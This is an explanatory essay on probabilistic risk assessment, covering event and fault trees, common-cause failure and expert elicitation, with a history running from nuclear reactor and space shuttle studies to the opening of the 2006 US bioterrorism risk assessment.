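# Probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear and aerospace safety, applied to biological and AI misuse

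## How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a rare disaster will happen and how much harm it will do. An insurer can estimate the frequency of car crashes from last year's claims, but there have been too few reactor meltdowns to do the same for them. PRA instead breaks the disaster into smaller events that are common enough to have records, such as a power line coming down or a pump failing to start. The analyst assigns each event a probability, multiplies the probabilities together, and uses the result to estimate the harm.

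Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. After 2001, analysts applied it to bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, and since 2025 researchers have proposed using it to estimate how much AI systems increase the risk of biological and cyber attacks. The method is harder to apply in these later uses because the cause of harm is a person who chooses and adapts, and because almost no data exist. How much of the method still applies depends on what the original calculation requires.

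### Three questions

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two engineering consultants, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, sᵢ, with a probability pᵢ and a consequence xᵢ. The risk is the complete list of these triplets:

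R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

This differs from the more familiar formula, "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. An accident that kills one person every ten years and one that kills 10,000 people every 100,000 years both average 0.1 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. To keep the whole range of outcomes, Kaplan and Garrick sorted the scenarios by severity and added up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows, for any level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk as a probability distribution over outcomes, and contrasts this with qualitative assessments that end in adjectives such as "small".

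Kaplan and Garrick also argued that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People accept a risk in exchange for a benefit, so the risk curve for one option means little until it is compared with the costs, benefits and risks of the alternatives.

### A reactor with two generators

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that carry the heat away need electricity. If the grid fails, the plant depends on its backup generators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) reports that loss of grid power can account for most of the risk at some plants, excluding external hazards such as earthquakes.

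Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and has two backup generators, A and B, each of which fails 5% of the times it is needed. (These numbers are illustrative.) Losing grid power is the initiating event. An event tree starts there and branches on whether each safeguard works. If A works, the plant has power and that path ends. If A fails, the path branches again on whether B works, so the tree has three ends: A works, A fails but B works, or both fail.

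| Path | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, A works | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Grid fails, A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.00475 |
| Grid fails, A fails, B fails | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.00025 |

The three frequencies add up to 0.1, as they must. The plant loses all power 2.5 times in 10,000 years. Only the initiating event has a rate per year; each later event has a probability conditional on what has already happened along that path.

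Analysts can extend the tree to include consequences. If crews restore power before the fuel overheats in nine out of ten such blackouts, then 2.25 in 10,000 a year end in an expensive shutdown and 0.25 in 10,000 end in core damage. The risk curve shows "a blackout or worse" at 2.5 in 10,000 a year and "core damage" at 0.25 in 10,000.

The 5% comes from a fault tree. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, in this case "no backup power", and works backward to find the combinations of causes that could produce it. Engineers learned the technique largely from a handbook that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1981. That handbook had become the leading technical source on the subject by the time NASA published its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* in 2002.

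Most junctions in a fault tree are AND gates or OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it happens. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities below, minus the overlap where events happen together. Analysts often ignore the overlap when the probabilities are small.

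In the example, "no backup power" sits above an AND gate, since A and B must both fail. Each generator's failure sits above an OR gate: it may fail to start (say 2%) or start and then stop (3%), which makes 5%. From a finished tree the analyst extracts the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic failures that together bring about the unwanted event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would save the plant. This tree has four:

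- A fails to start and B fails to start: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
- A fails to start and B stops: 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006
- A stops and B fails to start: 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006
- A stops and B stops: 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009

They sum to 0.0025, and multiplying by the 0.1 grid failures a year gives 2.5 in 10,000 again. This arithmetic hardly needed a tree, but a plant with thousands of components does. The list of cut sets is often more useful than the total, because engineers can use it to see which short combinations to break up. A cut set with a single member deserves the most attention. If both generators drew on one fuel tank, contaminated fuel would be such a set, and the second generator would add no protection against it.

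### One cause, two failures

Many shared causes are harder to spot on a drawing than a shared fuel tank. The same technician may have serviced both machines wrongly, or the same factory may have made the same faulty part for each. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure probabilities then underestimates the chance that they all fail.

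The simplest correction is the beta-factor method. It splits each component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a part βQ in which every component in the group fails together. Let 10% of generator failures have a shared cause, so that β = 0.1. The 5% then splits into 4.5% independent and 0.5% shared, and the chance that both generators fail becomes:

0.045 × 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.007025

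Multiplying this by 0.1 grid failures a year gives about 7 blackouts in 10,000 years, 5 of them from the shared term. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, although each generator is as reliable as before.

The correction also changes which improvements look worthwhile. If failures were independent, adding a third generator would cut the frequency of blackouts twentyfold. With β at 10%, it cuts the frequency only from 7 to about 5.1 in 10,000, because the shared cause disables the third generator too. Replacing one of the two generators with a different make, if that lowered β to 2%, would cut the frequency to about 3.4 in 10,000 without the purchase of a third.

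The method is crude, though, and the third generator exposes the weakness. Beta-factor arithmetic treats every shared cause as fatal to the whole group, when some causes would disable two machines and spare the third. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its analysts use, describes finer models that have largely replaced it. The agency's own models use "alpha factors", which analysts calculate by counting past events: of all the recorded failures in groups of three generators, what fraction took out exactly one, exactly two, or all three? For a group of three, of which one is enough, the probability of total failure is:

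(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

If the fractions were 90%, 7% and 3%, the plant with three generators would black out about 1.8 times in 10,000 years, compared with 5.1 under the cruder method. The handbook still allows the beta factor where data on shared causes are scarce, as they are for nearly everyone who has borrowed PRA from the nuclear industry.

Data are scarce even within the nuclear industry. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, faulty packing disabled cooling pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by a steam turbine. Engineers pair the two types so that a single cause will not stop both. Yet the NRC advises against modelling such failures explicitly. It judges that there are so few cases that the numbers would add more uncertainty than they removed, and it tells analysts to note instead that their risk estimate may be too low.

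Causes that affect two reactors on one site present a similar difficulty. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 linked only about a tenth of them to similar components in different reactors. Until better estimates exist, NRC analysts are to multiply the ordinary factors by 0.1 in those cases. This is a sensible stopgap, but it is more a judgement informed by data than a measurement, even in a field with decades of failure reports.

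### Where the numbers come from when they are uncertain

So far every input has been a single number, but the 5% is an estimate and might be wrong. Kaplan and Garrick described three kinds of evidence for such an estimate: general knowledge of how the machine works, the record of similar machines elsewhere, and the record of this one. Bayes' theorem combines them. The first two supply a starting distribution, and the third updates it. If generators elsewhere failed in 5 of 100 attempts, and the plant's own failed in 3 of 20, an analyst who gives every attempt equal weight would estimate 8 in 120, or 6.7%. The local record alone would give 15%, but that estimate would rest on only three failures.

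When there are no records to combine, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists. The organiser first defines the quantity precisely enough that everyone answers the same question. Each specialist then gives a best guess and a range, typically as low, middle and high values, with a stated chance that the true value lies between the low and high ones. In some procedures, the specialists discuss their reasons and answer again. In others, the organiser tests them on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those whose ranges contained the true value about as often as they claimed.

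Kaplan and Garrick accepted numbers of this sort. Without enough data, they wrote, there is "nothing else one can do but use probability". They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure. That is an ideal, because real specialists bring different experience to the same evidence. The way an organiser combines their answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose one specialist puts the generators' failure probability at 1% and another at 9%. The ordinary average is 5%. The geometric mean, which analysts often prefer for quantities that range over several powers of ten, is 3%. Leaving shared causes aside, the ordinary average gives 2.5 blackouts in 10,000 years and the geometric mean gives 0.9.

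Averaging the specialists' estimates also discards their disagreement, which affects the answer. The two generators are the same type, so if the pessimist is right about one, he is right about both. If the specialists are equally likely to be right, the chance of a double failure is either 0.01 × 0.01 or 0.09 × 0.09, which average to 0.0041. The blackout frequency is then 4.1 in 10,000, not the 2.5 in 10,000 obtained by averaging the estimates first.

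PRA separates chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Even if analysts knew that a plant's blackout frequency was exactly 7 per 10,000 years, they could not predict the year of the next one. The plant would have just under a 3% chance of at least one blackout over a 40-year working life, and only changing the plant, not studying it further, could change that chance. Uncertainty about whether the true frequency is 7 or 70 per 10,000 years is epistemic, and more records could resolve it.

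Kaplan and Garrick called the two ideas "frequency" and "probability". Frequency was the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, such as running the same plant for millions of years. Probability was a degree of confidence, which they calibrated with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident of something as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Their full definition of risk puts a probability on each possible frequency, which turns the single risk curve into a family of curves. The analyst can then say, for instance, that she is 90% confident that blackouts happen no more than a given number of times in 10,000 years.

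Computing such a family by hand is impractical for a large model, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, works through the trees with those values, stores the result and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. When the results are sorted by size, 90% of them lie between the 500th and the 9,500th, which gives the range. The draws must also reflect any dependence between inputs. In the example of the two specialists, a program that drew a separate failure probability for each generator would again give an average of 2.5 and miss the effect.

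The shared-cause part of the blackout frequency shows how the ranges grow. It is the product of three inputs (grid failures, generator failures and β) and has a central value of 5 in 10,000. If each input is independently uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7. Its 90% range is roughly 0.7 to 34 in 10,000. This is narrower than the factor of 27 from setting every input to its extreme at once, because high and low draws partly cancel. The average of all the runs is close to 10 in 10,000, double the central value, because a few very high results raise it. With ten such inputs, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 32 either way. An analyst who reports only one number from such a chain has to say whether it is the middle or the average, because the two can differ widely.

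Unlike an event tree, which runs in one direction and in a fixed order, a Bayesian network can use evidence about any variable to update the probabilities of the others. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. With the numbers above (Q at 5%, β at 10%), a network for the two generators would have a variable for the shared cause, with arrows to both machines. Before any evidence arrives, B has a 5% chance of failing. If A fails, B's chance rises to 14%, because A's failure is some evidence that the shared cause is present. If both fail, there is a 71% probability that the shared cause is the explanation. A network is therefore useful when information arrives piecemeal, but it requires people to supply many more probabilities than a simple tree does.

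### What the method takes for granted

A PRA assumes that its list of scenarios is close to complete. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear plants, said that no list could be, and they worried about accidents that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same is true of any alternative to reactors, so it cannot count against reactors alone. They also proposed adding a scenario called "other" to the list and using Bayes' theorem to estimate its frequency from the fact that it had never happened.

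The reply has merit, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If surprises came once in 100 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 20,000, so a clean record of that length nearly rules out that frequency. If they came 7 times in 10,000 reactor-years, as often as the blackouts in the example, the chance would be about one half. A whole class of unknown accidents could therefore pose as much risk as the analysis calculated without appearing in the data. Garrick himself later called incompleteness the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

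The calculation also assumes that the analyst has modelled how the steps depend on one another, including how the safeguards depend on the initiating event. The beta factor covers causes that the two generators share with each other, but not causes that they share with the grid. Suppose that one grid failure in ten comes from a flood, and that half of those floods also disable both generators. Although every figure in the original tree could still be right for an ordinary day, that path alone produces 50 blackouts in 10,000 years, seven times the total so far.

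Finally, the analysis must not change the probabilities it uses. The plant's owners may well respond to it by buying a different make of generator, but the analyst then updates the inputs and recalculates. Drawing a fault tree does not change how often the existing generators fail, and a storm is no more likely when one of them is under repair. An attacker, however, might wait for a repair before striking, especially after reading the analysis.

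## Reactors and spacecraft, 1957 to 2011

Through the 1950s and 1960s, US regulators drew up a short list of severe reactor failures, the design basis accidents, and required designers to show that a plant would survive them. They did not require anyone to show how likely an accident was. The accident they feared most was a sudden break in a large cooling pipe, which would drain the water from the core. If the emergency pumps and the containment building could handle that, regulators assumed they could handle anything smaller.

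### Worst cases without odds

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on nuclear insurance and wanted to know how much damage a reactor accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage in a report usually known as WASH-740. If a pipe broke and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how opponents of nuclear power used the report, and how the AEC spent years looking for a credible probability to present alongside the estimated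 deaths.

Reactors had grown, and an update in 1964 and 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor used the few operating records to estimate that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000. Another estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. Regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

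In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. Until then, reactor supporters could argue that containment would hold. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that they could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to call it improbable instead.

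The available probability estimates were inadequate. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when something went wrong were less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the problem, allowed for common-cause failures, such as the manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. The dispute led AEC staff to state an informal target for the first time, of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years and no more than one per ten million from any single type of accident. It would have taken generations of operating experience to check whether reactors met this target.

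In Britain, the nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 that the more radioactivity an accident released, the rarer it had to be. He drew this limit as a curve and made it steeper for the largest releases, because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

By 1972 a court had ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards, and a senator had asked for the unpublished update to WASH-740. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the probabilities and the consequences of accidents. Some AEC leaders hoped his study would supersede WASH-740. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who interviewed him, wondered whether the AEC dared start the study before it knew how to do it.

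### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took Rasmussen's team of about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC had taken over regulation from the AEC that January. The team analysed two plants in detail, one for each of the main American designs, the pressurised-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, and the boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam in the core. The team used event trees and fault trees to estimate how likely each release of radioactivity was, then combined the results with weather records and census data to estimate deaths, illness and property damage.

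These were some of the results for the pressurised-water plant:

| Initiating event | Frequency per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Pipe break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 5 | 6 |

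The large pipe break contributed less than a tenth of the total. The smallest breaks were ten times as frequent, and the high-pressure pumps that dealt with them were not much more reliable than the pumps for large breaks.

The last row comes from a chain like the one in the two-generator example. The plant loses grid power 0.2 times a year. The backup pumps that carry away the core's heat then fail 1.5 times in 10,000. In one case in five, crews do not restore power within about an hour, so the frequency is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or 6 in a million a year. With grid power available, the same pumps would fail only 4 times in 100,000, so the team could not use that everyday rate in this chain. Much of the difference came from the diesel generators. Two reactors shared one of them, and it could supply only one reactor in a blackout.

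Human error appeared throughout the trees. After a pipe break, for instance, operators had to realign the emergency cooling system when the first stage of pumping ended, and the chance of failure at that point depended largely on whether they did it correctly.

One of the most useful findings concerned two valves in series that kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of low-pressure piping. One valve could stick open without anyone noticing, and if the other then failed, the piping would burst outside the containment. This path produced only about 4 core melts per million reactor-years, but it accounted for most of the probability of a very large release at that plant. Testing the valves monthly would make this path about 20 times less likely.

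The overall estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way. That was fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that experts had repeated for years. Rasmussen had given the AEC much the same figure in 1973, before doing much fault-tree work.

The estimated consequences were milder than those in WASH-740. The most likely core melt would kill nobody in the short term, and about 1 in 170 core melts would kill more than ten people. The executive summary compared these numbers with everyday dangers. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, had added the comparison with other risks to the plan. Critics objected to comparing well-measured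 risks, such as plane crashes, with highly uncertain calculations.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose seven members included critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but many of the calculations deficient. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The study team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which pushed the estimate up, and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which probably pushed it down. The reviewers were sure only that the factor of five was too small. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

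The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. The chance was 1 in a trillion if rods failed independently, and 1 in a million if every rod failed in 1% of the cases in which one did. The team took the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They thought the 1 in a trillion figure absurd, yet including it made the estimate a thousand times lower than 1 in a million. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million.

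NRC staff had a better way of estimating whether the whole shutdown system would work, based on an actual failure. A test at a German reactor had found such a system out of action, and the staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If crews test the system monthly, a fault lasts two weeks on average before anyone finds it. The system would therefore be out of action about 6 of every 100,000 times the plant needed it, four to five times the study's estimate. A single event is thin evidence for this figure.

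The reviewers also complained that the team had extended its results from two reactors to a hundred without widening the uncertainty, even though many plants lacked an automatic pump shutoff that made one type of core melt ten times less likely at the boiling-water plant in the study. They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team thought. They agreed with earlier critics that no set of trees could be complete, and said an analyst could only try to show that the omissions were small. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

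Lewis and colleagues nevertheless wanted the NRC to use PRA more, mainly to compare accidents and set priorities. They said that when data were missing, analysts should map the possible accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, and should not be pressed to quantify everything. They also noted that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error.

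In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of overall risk, as quoted by the campaign group WISE International. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled a chilling effect on the staff, according to the agency's own history.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, though the containment held and little radioactivity escaped. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the combination that Rasmussen's team had emphasised and the NRC had neglected. Official inquiries called for more use of PRA. Wellock (2011) recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study*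 that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important to licensing, regulation and research. Advocates of numerical risk models for AI now cite this recovery in PRA's standing.

The study had not predicted the accident, however. Many of the human errors in its trees were steps that someone forgot or carried out wrongly. At Three Mile Island, the operators deliberately turned down working pumps because they misunderstood the plant's condition. An analyst can count how often people forget a valve, but has much less data for estimating how often they will reason their way into the wrong action.

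### Five plants and a target

The NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in NUREG-1150. Two groups of outside experts reviewed the 1989 draft before the NRC published the final version in December 1990. Where records were lacking, the analysts elicited estimates from panels of experts, and they published ranges alongside their averages. For failures inside the plant, the average estimates ran from about 4 core melts per million reactor-years at the best plant to more than 300 per million at the worst, before its owner made changes. Rasmussen observed that the new estimates agreed closely with his own and that the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

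The reviewers' doubts about fires and earthquakes were justified. At Peach Bottom, the boiling-water plant that both studies analysed, fires contributed about four times as much risk of core damage as failures inside the plant. The plant's estimated risk from earthquakes varied by a factor of more than 20, depending on which of two forecasts of ground shaking the analysts used.

By then the NRC also had an official target, set in 1986, that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already faced. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a reactor accident could add at most 5 in 10 million. The chance of dying from cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit for cancer deaths was 2 in a million. Checking a plant against these limits requires modelling weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so in 1990 the NRC accepted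 a simpler substitute, a core-damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls such figures surrogates for the health objectives.

Regulators use the target as a benchmark for decisions, not as a legal limit on each plant. With about 110 American reactors running, it would still allow an average of roughly one core melt in the country every 90 years.

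### Missiles, shuttles and airliners

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the Minuteman nuclear missile, whose launch controls had to work on command and never fire it by accident. Rasmussen's team credited its methods to the Department of Defense and NASA, but NASA distrusted the overall probabilities that such methods produced. Early in the Apollo programme, an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that NASA gave up numerical risk analysis. Its engineers relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis. They listed how each component could fail and marked the components whose failure would destroy the vehicle, but the list did not show which failures were likely.

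The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, after hot gas escaped through a seal in a booster rocket. All seven crew members died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely the loss of a shuttle was. In an appendix to the commission's report, he recorded estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

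Feynman compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of about 2,900 earlier launches, or 1 in 24. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket and 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 1. This confused the reliability the programme needed with the reliability it had. Even 25 flights were enough to tell the two estimates apart, because the chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were right and more than 1 in 5 if the engineers were.

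NASA returned to PRA after the accident. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on re-entry. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and they identified insulation breaking off the fuel tank as one of the hazards. In 2003 a piece of that insulation destroyed Columbia. The analysis had drawn attention to this kind of danger, although the insulation hit carbon panels on the front edge of the wing rather than the tiles they had studied.

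Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned since. They estimated that each of the first nine flights had about a 1 in 9 chance of killing the crew, and each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last, about 1 in 10. By the final flights, the estimated risk had fallen to about 1 in 90. On these figures, NASA had a 6% chance of getting through the first 25 flights without a loss. Over all 135 flights, it lost two shuttles, or about 1 in every 68 flights.

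The recalculated figures are much closer to the engineers' estimates than to the managers'. They are not a successful forecast, though, because they include the dangers from the booster seals and the insulation, which the two accidents had already shown to be important.

Civil aviation regulators based their limit on accident records. At the time, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new airliners to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally, so each was allowed to happen no more than once per billion flight hours. This limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, though people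 often quote it as the limit for a whole aircraft.

A manufacturer cannot test for a failure expected once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so it uses fault trees instead. To guard against errors in the calculations, the rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer says it is. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can also check the assumptions against operating experience. Nuclear regulators have far less operating experience to use.

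### Predictions against the record

The nuclear record does allow a rough test. The table below shows how often one would expect at least as many core-melt accidents as actually happened, if the true frequency were the study's 1 in 20,000 or the NRC's target of 1 in 10,000. It counts three accidents at power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. (The reactor-years are approximate, and the table leaves out several partial melts at small early reactors.)

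| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents | Chance if 1 in 20,000 | Chance if 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US reactors, up to Three Mile Island | 300 | 1 | 1.5% | 3% |
| All US reactors to 2011 | 3,600 | 1 | 16% | 30% |
| All reactors worldwide to 2011 | 14,500 | 3 | 4% | 18% |

The first row makes the study look worse than it should, because a count that stops at an accident exaggerates the accident rate. The American record to 2011 is compatible with either figure. Worldwide, there was one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, which is four times the study's estimate and just within its stated uncertainty of a factor of five. However, Rasmussen's team studied only American designs, and the worldwide count includes Chernobyl, a very different reactor with no Western-style containment.

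Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate and are reasonably compatible with any true frequency from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 18,000. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents raises the observed rate to 1 in 2,900, because three melted at Fukushima. The record is also too short to confirm the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports the physicist M. V. Ramana's objections to two of them: one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for Areva's EPR and one in about two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. By 2011, all the world's reactors together had run for less than 1% of either period.

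Near misses are more common than core melts, so they allow a finer test of the estimates, but analysts disagreed about them too. After the Lewis review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. It also argued that the error ranges were 13 times too narrow, so the study's defenders agreed with Lewis on that point. In 1982 the same company, which had also worked on the original study, concluded that the estimates had been too low. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the new figure was 30 times too high. Later counts of near misses at Western plants suggested a large improvement after Three Mile Island and frequencies close to those in recent PRAs. But those counts use parts of PRA to judge how close each near miss came to a melt, so they are not a fully independent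 check.

The study did worse on the cost of an accident. Rasmussen's team estimated that 99% of core melts would cause less than $4 billion of damage outside the plant. The worst case would cause about $14 billion of damage, or roughly $60 billion in 2016 dollars, and might force people out of 290 square miles. The team expected it once in a billion reactor-years. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation and decontamination after Fukushima at over $100 billion, and the evacuation zone there covered more than 400 square miles. The study was closer on early deaths, since radiation killed nobody in the short term at either Three Mile Island or Fukushima.

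Fukushima is also the best case for critics who say that PRA leaves out what nobody imagined, although some people had imagined this danger. An earthquake cut off grid power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators at a plant originally designed to withstand less than 6 metres. Japanese PRAs of the time dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. Rasmussen's team had considered large waves at American coastal sites but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest wave they expected. In 2008 the owner's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima site, but the company had not acted on the result before the disaster. A complete list of scenarios would not have helped much if managers were free to disregard this one.

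Defenders of the method usually reply that PRA ranks weaknesses well even when its totals are wrong. An error that makes every estimate ten times too low does not change their order. The valves in Rasmussen's pressurised-water plant support this view, since the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. The small leaks and the shuttle tiles also support it.

But the ranking covers only what the analysts chose to calculate. Rasmussen's team ranked fires low by qualitative judgement, and had to reconsider when a fire burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The team then estimated that such fires could add about 20% to the frequency of core melts. Comparisons between plants are also unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated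 that an accident was 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but after some recalculation the difference fell to a factor of two. The group also objects that the NRC has let owners cut back on tests and inspections based on such estimates. If an estimate is too low, these cuts can make the plant less safe.

The Rasmussen team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 covers only accidents. The team did not try to rank sabotage, writing that no comprehensive method existed for estimating the probability of a deliberate attack on any target. It still judged a successful attack unlikely, because of security measures and the difficulty of damaging a reactor, and expected the harm to be no worse than in the largest accident it analyzed.

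## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

Thirty years after Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations, the US government used event trees to estimate the risk of biological attacks. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001. The government could not prepare equally for every disease an attacker might use, so it wanted to know which posed the greatest risk. In April 2004, President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on research and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to produce one every two years.

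The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called its first assessment the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA). Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio, completed it in nine months, and DHS sent it to the White House on 31 January 2006 (*U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC*, CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, 2019). The report is classified, so outsiders know its methods mostly from a review that DHS requested from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, and from the department's reply.

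### How the model worked

DHS based its method on NUREG-1150, the study of five nuclear plants. In place of a broken pipe or a grid failure, the initiating event was a group's decision to attack. The event tree then followed the attack through a fixed sequence of 17 stages, which the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* sets out in detail:

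| Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | How often the group starts an attack (four possible rates) |
| 2 | The type of target (eight) |
| 3 | The biological agent (28) |
| 4–15 | How the group obtains, produces, transports and releases the agent, with four chances for the authorities to stop it |
| 16 | Whether the group attacks again |
| 17 | Whether and how the authorities detect the attack |

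Every branch had a probability, whether it stood for a decision by the attackers or a success by the police. The first three stages had 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 combinations, and all 17 stages had about a billion. Most of these paths were impossible or ended early, for instance when the authorities caught the group. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios, and another had only 1,184.

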